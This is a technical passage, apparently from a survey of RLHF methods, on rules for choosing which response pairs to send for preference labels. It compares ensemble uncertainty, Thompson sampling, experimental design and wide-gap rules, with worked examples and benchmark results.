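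In practice, penalties are often weak. Li and Yan cite values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and DEPO worked best at 0.03. At these values, greedy sampling has no meaningful guarantee, and the logarithmic rate of optimistic methods improves on the ordinary square-root rate only after about $D/\beta^2$ queries. With a reward that depends on 100 features, this is a million queries at $\beta=0.1$ and 100 million at $\beta=0.01$, far more labels than a developer could buy from people.

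## Asking about the pair the reward model is least sure of

An exploration bonus changes what the policy generates. A developer can instead leave the training objective unchanged, sample more candidate responses than the labeller will see, and request a label only for the pair that would improve the reward model most. The policy benefits indirectly because it trains on more accurate rewards.

Machine learning researchers call this *active learning*, and RLHF has used it from the start. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated control tasks, using comparisons between short clips of behaviour. They fitted several reward predictors to the same comparisons and asked about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. To see which parts of the method mattered, they also tested a version that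 picked its queries at random and another that collected all its comparisons at the start of training. The second version worked badly. As the agent's behaviour changed, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour.

The case for choosing queries by disagreement was weaker. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation on this question, describes the 2017 results as mixed and finds that any advantage over random queries depends heavily on the environment and the task. The number of queries used to train the initial ensemble may matter too. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), disagreement beat random choice on a simulated running task with 25, 50 or 100 initial queries, but the advantage was largest at 50. Probably 25 queries are too few to make the ensemble's disagreement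 informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without active selection.

Early evidence from language models was discouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested an ensemble of fine-tuned language models, each with a newly initialised final layer, and found that choosing data by their disagreement was no better than choosing at random. On a synthetic dataset, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate where its members agreed more closely. The members may have been too alike, since they shared nearly all their starting weights.

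### Ignorance and close calls

An ensemble can distinguish a close call from ignorance, even when the average prediction is 50% in both cases. Let $p_k$ be the probability that member $k$ gives to the first response winning, $\bar p$ the average over $K$ members, and $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which is highest at 50%. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is

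$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. Their difference measures how much the label would reveal about which member is right. The variance of $p_k$ across the ensemble is a simpler measure of the same thing.

| Predictions of the members | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty within members | Epistemic part | Variance |
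|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| All 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

A rule based on total uncertainty would treat the top three rows alike and use many labels on ties. Near-ties are common enough for this to matter. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, fitted a simulated labeller to human comparisons, and two of its labels for the same query agreed only about 62% of the time on average. A labeller that picked one response over the other with 75% probability on every query would agree with itself about that often.

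Taking the variance over preference probabilities rather than rewards also matters. Suppose half the members put response A ahead of B by 5 points and the other half put it ahead by 15. The variance of the reward gap is 25, but all the members predict that A will win more than 99% of the time, so the label will hardly help to choose between the members. The variance of the preference probability is only about 0.00001, so a rule that uses it will pass over this pair.

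### Many small heads on one network

With a linear reward, Xiong and colleagues could use a formula to calculate, from the pairs already labelled, how uncertain the reward model was about a new pair. A neural network has no such formula, and training a hundred separate copies of a nine-billion-parameter model to measure how much they disagree would take far too much computation. The usual compromise is to share one large network, the *backbone*, which turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding. Many small networks, called *heads*, each turn that embedding into a reward. The backbone runs once per response, and the heads add little computation.

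The heads start from different random weights and learn from the same labels. Training pulls their predictions together on responses like those already labelled, but much of the initial difference remains on unfamiliar responses. This remaining difference measures the model's uncertainty. Researchers call a reward model of this kind an *epistemic neural network*. It takes an extra input, the *epistemic index*, which selects one of the plausible reward functions.

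The differences must not disappear too soon. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalise each head for moving away from its own initial weights. Asghari and colleagues build the differences in more firmly. If $h$ is the embedding, the reward from ensemble member $k$ is

$$r_k=m_0(h)+q_k(h)+d_k(h)$$

where $m_0$ is the best single estimate, $q_k$ is a random network that never changes, and $d_k$ is a network that learns. Suppose that, for some response, $q_k$ adds 1 to the reward in one member and subtracts 1 in another. If the labels say enough about responses like this one, the two $d_k$ learn to cancel these amounts and the members agree. Otherwise the gap remains. The design has 100 such members and, according to Asghari and colleagues, adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. Only the single estimate trains the backbone, which stays frozen while the members learn.

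Dwaracherla and colleagues checked that their ten heads represented real uncertainty. The ensemble was about as good as a single reward model at predicting one label at a time, but much better at predicting several labels jointly. For the pair on which half the heads give A a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the chance that A wins one comparison is 50%, as for a tie. But the chance that A wins two in a row is 41%, compared with 25% for a tie. A reward model that can't represent its own uncertainty can't capture this difference, because it treats both pairs as ties.

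Sharing a backbone gives every head the same blind spots. If the embedding doesn't distinguish a sound argument from a plausible but false one, no head can, and the whole ensemble may agree on the wrong reward. Asghari and colleagues suggest that modelling uncertainty deeper in the network could improve their method.

### Two rules for picking the pair

Once an ensemble exists, the developer still needs a rule for turning its disagreement into a query. The most direct rule, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call *infomax*, picks the pair with the highest variance in preference probability:

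$$(y_1,y_2)=\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_k\Big[\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

*Double Thompson sampling* picks a head at random from the same ensemble and takes the candidate that head scores highest. It then does the same with another randomly chosen head. If both heads score the same response highest, it draws again, up to a fixed number of times, before falling back on a random candidate. Each response in the query therefore usually has some chance of being the best.

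Suppose an ensemble gives four candidates these rewards.

| Candidate | Half of the heads | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 1 |

Infomax compares C with D, because the heads predict either a 95% or a 5% chance that C wins, a variance of 0.20. For A against B, they predict either a 73% or a 27% chance that A wins, a variance of only 0.05. But every head scores C and D below A and B. Double Thompson sampling almost always compares A with B, the only candidates with a chance of being the best.

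The case for infomax is that a reward model generalises, so whatever makes C better than D may also matter for other prompts, where the responses are good. The case for double Thompson sampling is that the developer wants good responses and doesn't need a precise ranking of bad ones. The examples suggest that the better rule depends partly on how many candidates can already be ruled out as the best.

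### The first gains with language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared these rules with two that do not use the reward model's uncertainty. *Passive exploration* drew both responses from the language model. *Boltzmann exploration* chose each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the candidate's estimated reward and a smaller $\tau$ favours high rewards more strongly.

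The experiment used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to generate responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. In every version except the passive one, the program generated 100 candidates per prompt and chose two. It updated the reward model after every 32 queries. The simulated labeller was a separate reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro. This labeller correctly predicted about 75% of the human labels in Anthropic's data.

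To test each reward model, Dwaracherla and colleagues generated 100 new responses for each held-out prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The simulated labeller then compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Over five random seeds, double Thompson sampling gave the best results. It matched passive exploration's performance at 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that didn't help find good responses. Boltzmann exploration was the best method without uncertainty estimates, and the large gap between it and double Thompson sampling is the clearest evidence that the ensemble helped.

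One prompt with two good responses illustrates the difference between double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration. The simulated labeller prefers the first response 57.5% of the time, but both reward models at times favoured the second. Under double Thompson sampling, the range of plausible predictions continued to include the right answer, and the estimate had recovered by 40,000 queries. Under Boltzmann exploration, the reward model ended up favouring the wrong response.

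Dwaracherla and colleagues describe their results as the first to show a substantial benefit from active exploration in tuning language models. However, the language model stayed fixed and produced the same kinds of responses throughout, so the reward model was never tested against a policy that was learning to exploit it.

The tenfold figure also needs careful interpretation because all the performance curves flattened, and on a flattened curve a small improvement in quality corresponds to a large saving in labels. If each doubling of the labels added one point to the win rate, a 3.3-point improvement would count as a tenfold saving. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the flattening to the limited capacity of the small reward heads.

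### Training the language model as well

Asghari and colleagues use the reward model's uncertainty to choose pairs during online training. Their online algorithm picks two of sixteen candidate responses at random and sends them to the labeller. Their *information-directed exploration* version instead computes the variance for all 120 possible pairs and sends the pair with the highest variance.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", so a label would show which classification is preferred. The reward model had not yet learned from any labels when it made these choices, so its heads were close to random functions of the embedding and the rule mainly found responses whose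 embeddings differ. As the model learns from labels, the variance begins to measure what they leave uncertain.

As in the online version, the policy also trains on the candidates with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. The reason becomes clear from the size of the policy update. For a pair $(y,y')$, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

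where $p$ is the reward model's estimate that $y$ wins. It then does the same for $y'$ with the order reversed. If the estimate stays near one half, as it may on a pair the reward model finds hard, the policy learns almost nothing from it. If the best candidate beats the worst with a probability of 0.95, the signals are about 0.45 and −0.45. The most useful question for the labeller is therefore often a poor training example for the policy.

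Without the small constant $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave worse results. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the two signals above become 0.50 and −0.40, so the update pushes the better response up more than it pushes the worse one down.

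The final test used 1,000 held-out prompts, on which the simulated labeller compared each policy with the starting model. Offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with fewer than 20,000, which is the basis for the tenfold reduction in labels that the paper reports.

Offline RLHF is a weak baseline for judging the value of uncertainty because the information-directed version also labels fresh responses, updates both models continuously, uses the affirmative nudge, and trains the policy on extra pairs without labels. The online version with random pairs does all of this too. Asghari and colleagues plot its win rates alongside the others and conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains. But the tenfold figure is for the two together, and they give no separate number for either, so it can't be credited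 to the selection rule.

A much larger number, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between methods. They then extended the curves for offline RLHF and information-directed exploration to the point where a million labels under the new method match a billion under the old one. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times that number.

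The result depends almost entirely on $b$. The saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million only if $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about seventyfold. Both curves also approach a 100% win rate, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues saw performance level off when the reward model reached the limit of its capacity.

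Asghari and colleagues used the variance rule even though infomax had done worse than double Thompson sampling in the earlier experiment. They don't explain the change, but the training loop may have removed much of infomax's disadvantage. In that experiment, Gemini Nano kept producing poor responses for infomax to compare. A policy that improves during training produces fewer of them, so the reward model's uncertainty is more likely to concern responses that matter. Still, uncertainty rules did poorly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which mixes responses from many models.

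### Choosing pairs by experimental design

Statisticians studied a related problem, *experimental design*, long before language models existed. The goal is to choose a small number of measurements that determine the unknown quantities as accurately as possible. For preferences, the measurements are comparisons, and the unknown quantities are the weights $\theta$ of a linear reward.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use this approach. Their method, APO, labels the pair with the largest value of

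$$\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_i \sigma'(\theta\cdot z_i)\,z_iz_i^{\top}$$

where $z$ is again the difference between the features of the two responses, and the sum runs over the labelled pairs. This is almost the same uncertainty as in the enhancer of Xiong and colleagues. The new factor $\sigma'$, the slope of the logistic function, gives less weight to labels on one-sided pairs because they reveal less. A close relative, *D-optimal design*, picks the pair that most increases the determinant of $H$, which shrinks the overall volume of plausible weights.

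Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that such rules look at the wrong thing. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 on one pair, give or take 2, and 0.2 on another, give or take 0.5. APO would label the pair with the wider margin of error. But its gap is somewhere between 1 and 5, so the better response is already known. On the other pair, the gap could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, and a label could still change the answer. Zhao and Jun therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

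$$D(z)-|\hat\theta\cdot z|$$

which is the margin of error $D$ minus the size of the estimated gap. The values here are −1 and 0.3, so the narrower but unsettled pair gets the label.

Labelling each pair only until its answer is clear can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun analyse $d$ pairs, each of which depends on a different feature. All but one have a reward gap of 1, and the last has a small gap $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule based only on the margin of error needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to find the better response in every pair, because it keeps labelling all the pairs about equally until the hardest one is settled. Their rule stops labelling each pair once its answer is clear, so it needs only $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two figures are 10,000 and 200.

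They also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm, with a main term that depends on

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\ \max_z\ \frac{z^{\top}H_\lambda^{-1}z}{|\theta^*\cdot z|^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of labels given to each pair, $H_\lambda$ is the matrix $H$ weighted by those shares, and $\theta^*$ contains the true weights. The denominator raises the requirement when some pairs are hard to tell apart. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor if the true reward gaps are bounded. However, that factor grows quickly with the gaps, and the full guarantee has other terms, including one for a warm-up phase.

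The main weakness is that Zhao and Jun want the reward model to predict the winner of every pair correctly, while a developer wants a policy that writes good responses. Misranking two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 loses at most 0.1 points of reward on that choice, but determining which is better takes on the order of a hundred labels. If both responses are poor, users may never see even that small benefit. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the responses, not just identify the best, but they leave open how much this improves the trained language model.

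Their tests used human labels, which is rare in this literature. The program picked pairs from Anthropic's existing comparisons, 50 at a time, and trained a linear reward on embeddings from a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Averaged over 50 runs, rewards trained on their rule's picks predicted held-out labels better than those trained on picks from APO, D-optimal design, random choice or two other rules. D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled. Picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly but finished strongly. Their rule combines these two criteria and did well throughout.

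Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models preferred the choices made with their rule, but the advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some error margins included zero. Neither test trained a policy, and both used labels from a fixed dataset, so they don't show how the rule would perform as the candidates change.

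*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies active selection to DPO, which has no separate reward model to measure uncertainty, so the language model itself has to provide the reward estimates. This avoids a second model, but the choice of which pairs to label then depends on the same network that is learning from the labels. Asghari and colleagues cite it among methods that update the policy directly, and report that those they tried could not compete with their own method, which uses a reward model. Other selection rules for DPO use the entropy of the policy's responses and the margin between their implicit rewards.

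### Deciding which prompts need a label

All these rules can waste labels on uninformative prompts. According to Singhal and colleagues, Das and colleagues prove in their work on APO that, with a realistic number of labels, choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave the policy a constant distance from the best one. Suppose that only one prompt in 100,000 reveals how much labellers value some feature. A random sample of 20,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt, so the policy may still respond badly when one comes up.

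The *suboptimality gap* in this work is the largest loss on any prompt, so this lower bound applies to the worst prompt. The average loss over ordinary use could still be tiny. The bound is a good reason to look for neglected prompts when rare failures are serious, as in medical advice, but a weaker one when the developer cares about average quality.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu et al.) introduces SEA, which has most of the components needed to choose prompts by uncertainty, though it doesn't choose them that way. SEA updates an ensemble of reward models and the policy together throughout training. For each query, it picks one response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the candidate whose comparison with that response is most uncertain. The label can therefore help show whether a response that may be the best actually is. SEA also trains the policy on some labels from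 the ensemble, which reduces the number of queries further.

AERO, from Singhal and colleagues, keeps this structure and uses uncertainty to decide who labels each prompt. Twenty heads each vote for the best of twenty candidates. If a share $v_j$ of the heads votes for candidate $j$, the *vote entropy* is

$$-\sum_j v_j\log v_j$$

Vote entropy is zero if all heads agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two candidates, and 1.03 if ten vote for one candidate, six for another and four for a third. In one run, at least a tenth of the prompts in a typical batch had a vote entropy of zero, and the median was about 0.41.

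AERO splits each batch of 128 prompts at the threshold that best separates high from low scores. This threshold maximises $w_0w_1(u_0-u_1)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the two groups' shares of the prompts and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average scores. Prompts above the threshold go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest. AERO starts doing this only after eight batches, or 1,024 prompts, because the votes of untrained heads mean little.

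The threshold depends on the other prompts in the batch, so AERO has no fixed level of uncertainty below which it skips labelling. It can still send many queries when uncertainty is fairly low for every prompt in the batch. In practice, the share sent to the labeller varied from 19% to 66%.

Another filter drops pairs that look like close calls, those where the heads' predictions have an average entropy above 0.6. This corresponds to a typical prediction between 29% and 71%. The filter can also drop pairs that aren't close, because a head that has learned little predicts something near 50% too. This fits with the filter dropping far more pairs just after the warm-up than later. Removing the filter made only a modest difference to the results.

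Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA, online DPO and COPO, a method with a count-based exploration bonus that they adapted to their setting. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, with the number of labels in brackets.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.1 | 10.1 | 29.7 |
| Online DPO | 8.8 (64,000) | 12.9 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |
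| COPO | 11.1 (64,000) | 12.5 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
| SEA | 11.5 (45,300) | 14.2 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| AERO | 11.7 (27,300) | 15.3 (31,500) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and roughly half as many as online DPO. Its score was clearly higher than SEA's only on Qwen. On the smallest model, the difference is well within the error margins, and Singhal and colleagues claim no clear winner. The results for the eight-billion-parameter model come from a single random seed. The large gains on AlpacaEval 2 didn't carry over to Arena-Hard, where that model's style-adjusted scores were 17.2 with AERO, 17.7 with online DPO and 17.0 before this training, with overlapping error margins.

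AERO had a higher average win rate at every number of labels than sending the same proportion of prompts to the labeller at random, and it did better overall in all three paired runs. This is good evidence that disagreement identifies prompts worth labelling. The automatic threshold matters less. Singhal and colleagues also tried sending a fixed share of each batch, chosen by highest vote entropy, and measured the win rate of the one-billion-parameter model against its starting version.

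| Share of prompts sent to the labeller | Labels used | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| AERO's threshold, about 46% | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Every result except AERO's comes from a single run, and the differences may be noise. But nearly four times as many labels brought no clear improvement, so most of the labels in this experiment seem to have been unnecessary. That makes it easier to use far fewer labels here than on a task where the reward model still had much to learn.

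When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the ensemble's labels against the simulated labeller, only 76.4% matched, even though AERO had chosen the pairs it could predict most confidently on the prompts where its heads agreed most. The policy still improved, perhaps because errors on individual pairs partly cancel out over thousands of updates.

The simulated labeller always gave the same answer to the same question, so its labels had none of the ambiguity of human preferences. The filter for close calls therefore dropped pairs that the labeller would have labelled consistently. Singhal and colleagues name tests with noisy and human feedback as the next step.

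AERO also needs more computation. Across three runs of the smallest model, it generated 3.84 million candidates, ten times as many as online DPO, and took about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67. However, it used 81,800 labels instead of 192,000. The extra computation is well worth it if people provide the labels, but much less clearly so if a reward model does.

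## Asking about the pair with the widest predicted gap

Rules based on uncertainty select pairs whose label is hard to predict. A developer can do almost the opposite and ask the labeller to compare a response that is probably very good with one that is probably much worse. The labeller will usually pick the expected winner, so the reward model may learn little from the label. But DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, and a pair with a large difference in quality may be a better training example than one with a small difference.

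### The best of n against the worst of n

The simplest version of this approach generates $n$ candidates, scores them with a reward model and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Suppose the rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two random responses then differ by $2/\sqrt\pi$ (about 1.13) on average. The average gap between the highest and lowest rewards widens as $n$ grows, quickly at first and then slowly.

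| Candidates | Average gap | Chance that the better response wins | Variance of the label | Information about one feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 76% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.12 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, at the average gap for each number of candidates, about 24 labels in 100 go to the worse response with two candidates and about 3 in 100 with sixteen. The labels with sixteen candidates are therefore much more accurate but also much more predictable.

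A predictable label can still be informative, as the last column shows for the simplest case, where the responses differ in a single feature and the developer wants to learn how much labellers value it. If the true weight is 1 and the responses differ by $g$, the information in a label is $g^2\sigma'(g)$. A wider gap makes the label less variable but more sensitive to the weight, and the information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, close to the gap between the best and worst of five candidates. A label on the best and worst of sixteen is still more informative than one on a random pair, but a label on the best and worst of 200 is only about half as informative as one on a random pair. Real responses differ in many features, so this is only a rough guide.

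Dong and colleagues used best-against-worst pairs in 2024 as a practical substitute for the main agent and the enhancer. Always taking the best of $n$ samples gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the policy is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, about 1.2 for eight samples and 1.8 for sixteen. The selected responses can therefore differ a lot in reward and still be ones the policy might well produce. Dong and colleagues describe their pairs as the best and worst of eight, although they generated sixteen responses per prompt. They dropped pairs of identical responses.

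| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8% |
| Three rounds of best against worst | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7% |

These were strong results at the time for an open model with eight billion parameters. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 of that size scored 22.9 and 20.6 on the two chat benchmarks. But the offline run used both older responses and different pairs, and no run drew random pairs from the same candidates. The results therefore support the recipe as a whole but don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

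### Learning from the difference

Later rules based on wide gaps draw on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes. In one experiment, the researchers defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. A three-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response before training. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, the number fell to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, it hardly changed.

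So the model learned from the pair which quality to increase, but not how far. That is useful if more of the quality is always better, and harmful if the quality is something like length or formatting that labellers value only up to a point.

The same approach worked at full scale. The developers of Tülu 3, an open language model, had built its preference data from much larger models' responses and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* kept the prompts but used a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to write every preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one to write every rejected response, with no labelling. Training the eight-billion-parameter Tülu model on these pairs raised its average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When GPT-4o later judged the same pairs, it agreed with the assumed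 order only 80.5% of the time, so the method worked even with many pairs in the wrong order.

The researchers then repeated the training with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance rose with the average gap between preferred and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, but wider gaps brought no further improvement. This is stronger evidence for avoiding narrow gaps than for seeking the widest one.

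Two pairings made the model worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these runs. The researchers suspect the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were far better than its own. The same problem may help explain why Tang and colleagues gained so little from offline training on the responses of much stronger policies.

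The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier. A student learns to prefer the answers of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

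Suppose the student's cosine is 0.5 and the teachers' cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, which correspond to accuracies of about 67%, 60% and 53%. The useful signal is positive, at 0.15, so it points the right way even though the student is better than both teachers. Training also pushes the student towards the teachers' errors, but in high dimensions these are rarely aligned with the student's own errors. The student therefore improves if training stops before the teachers' errors outweigh the useful signal. The factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ shrinks as the student improves, so a better student learns less from the same contrast.

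### Nine selection rules on the same prompts

If one model is reliably better than another, a developer can assume its responses are preferred and skip the labeling. A rule for choosing pairs is useful when the developer has many possible responses and doesn't know which will be good. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests nine such rules in that situation.

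For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote a response. To make the responses more varied, the program prompted each model to focus on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. An ensemble of reward estimates then predicted the quality of every response, and a selection rule picked a pair. A large language model labelled the pair by scoring each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects and choosing the one with the higher average. The program updated the ensemble after each batch of labels.

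Two of the rules are new. *Double reverse Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws one plausible reward function from the ensemble and takes the response it scores highest, then draws another and takes the response it scores lowest. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the widest gap under the most favourable assumptions:

$$(y_1,y_2)=\arg\max_{y\neq y'}\ \sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(y)+b\,s(y)\big]-\big[\hat r(y')-b\,s(y')\big]\Big)$$

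Here $\hat r$ is the average estimated reward, $s$ is the standard deviation across the ensemble, and $b$ is a constant. The first bracket is an optimistic estimate of the intended winner's reward, and the second is a pessimistic estimate of the intended loser's.

In the earlier example with four candidates, infomax compared the two weak ones, C and D, and double Thompson sampling compared the two strong ones, A and B. DRTS and DeltaUCB compare A or B with C or D. Every head already predicts the winner of such a pair, so the label is unlikely to change the reward model much, but the policy gets a clear example of a good response and a bad one.

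DeltaUCB also explores. Suppose a fifth candidate, E, has an average estimated reward of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With $b=1$, its optimistic estimate is 4.5, compared with 4 for A and B, so DeltaUCB pairs E with C or D. However, the label can show only whether E beats a weak response, which is little evidence of whether E is better than A. Li and Yan found the same weakness in comparisons with a poor reference policy.

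The researchers applied each rule to UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of about 60,000 prompts. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy on each finished dataset, starting from the same eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The table gives the policy's average gain on four benchmarks after DPO, from a starting score of 0.506. It also gives the reward model's gain, from 0.290, on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response.

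| Rule | Pair it picks | Responses judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the others | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst according to the labeller | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
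| Infomax | Widest range of plausible preference probabilities | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest choice for best response, and its strongest rival | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst response | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Widest gap under favourable assumptions | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

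The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 in the policy column and 0.02 in the reward model column as significant. By that standard, all four rules that aim for a wide gap produced far better policies than random choice, and the three methods based on uncertainty or on finding the best response produced worse policies than random choice. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses but often paired two of them, which gave the policy little contrast to learn from.

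Most of the advantage comes from two benchmarks, so the average makes it look more general than it is. Compared with random choice, DRTS gained 0.182 more on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.087 more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It gained only 0.031 more on school mathematics and 0.022 more on following precise instructions. DeltaUCB was slightly worse than random choice at following precise instructions.

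The rules ranked differently when judged by the reward models trained on their data. Infomax, which tied for last on policies, matched random choice or did slightly better, while DeltaQwen fell from first to last. The researchers attribute DeltaQwen's drop to the narrow range of responses that its two Qwen models produce. A reward model has to judge all kinds of responses, so training on varied responses matters more for it than a wide gap in every pair. Still, DeltaUCB produced the best reward model.

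These results help explain why infomax looked poor in *ActiveUltraFeedback* while Asghari and colleagues did well with a similar rule. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO trains the policy on exactly the pairs that the labeller saw, so each pair has to be both useful to label and useful to train on. Asghari and colleagues remove that constraint by adding extra training pairs.

The wide-gap rules also needed fewer labels. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat policies trained on 60,000 pairs from random choice, UltraFeedback's rule or the three methods in the middle of the table. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match reward models trained on a full dataset chosen without active selection. On three other collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts each, DRTS and DeltaUCB again produced better policies than the original preference data.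 Changing the training loss affected the results more than changing the prompts. With IPO and SimPO, another DPO-like loss, the two rules remained among the best, but random choice and double Thompson sampling also did well once the datasets were large.

The experiment was only partly online RLHF, because the ensemble learned as labels arrived, but the policies trained offline on the finished datasets and the responses came from 30 other models. A pool of responses from tiny to very large models contains much wider gaps than sixteen samples from one policy. Random pairs from such a pool also include many that the policy would never produce. The labels came from a language model that scored each response separately, so the experiment doesn't show how people would label the same pairs. It also required 30 responses per prompt, which is worthwhile only if labels cost more than generation.

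### When the extremes go wrong

The candidate with the highest score is often one that the reward model has overrated. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the highest-scored and lowest-scored of sixteen candidates then differ by about 5.0 on average, but their true rewards differ by about 2.5. The pair is still a good example on average, though less clear-cut than the reward model predicts.

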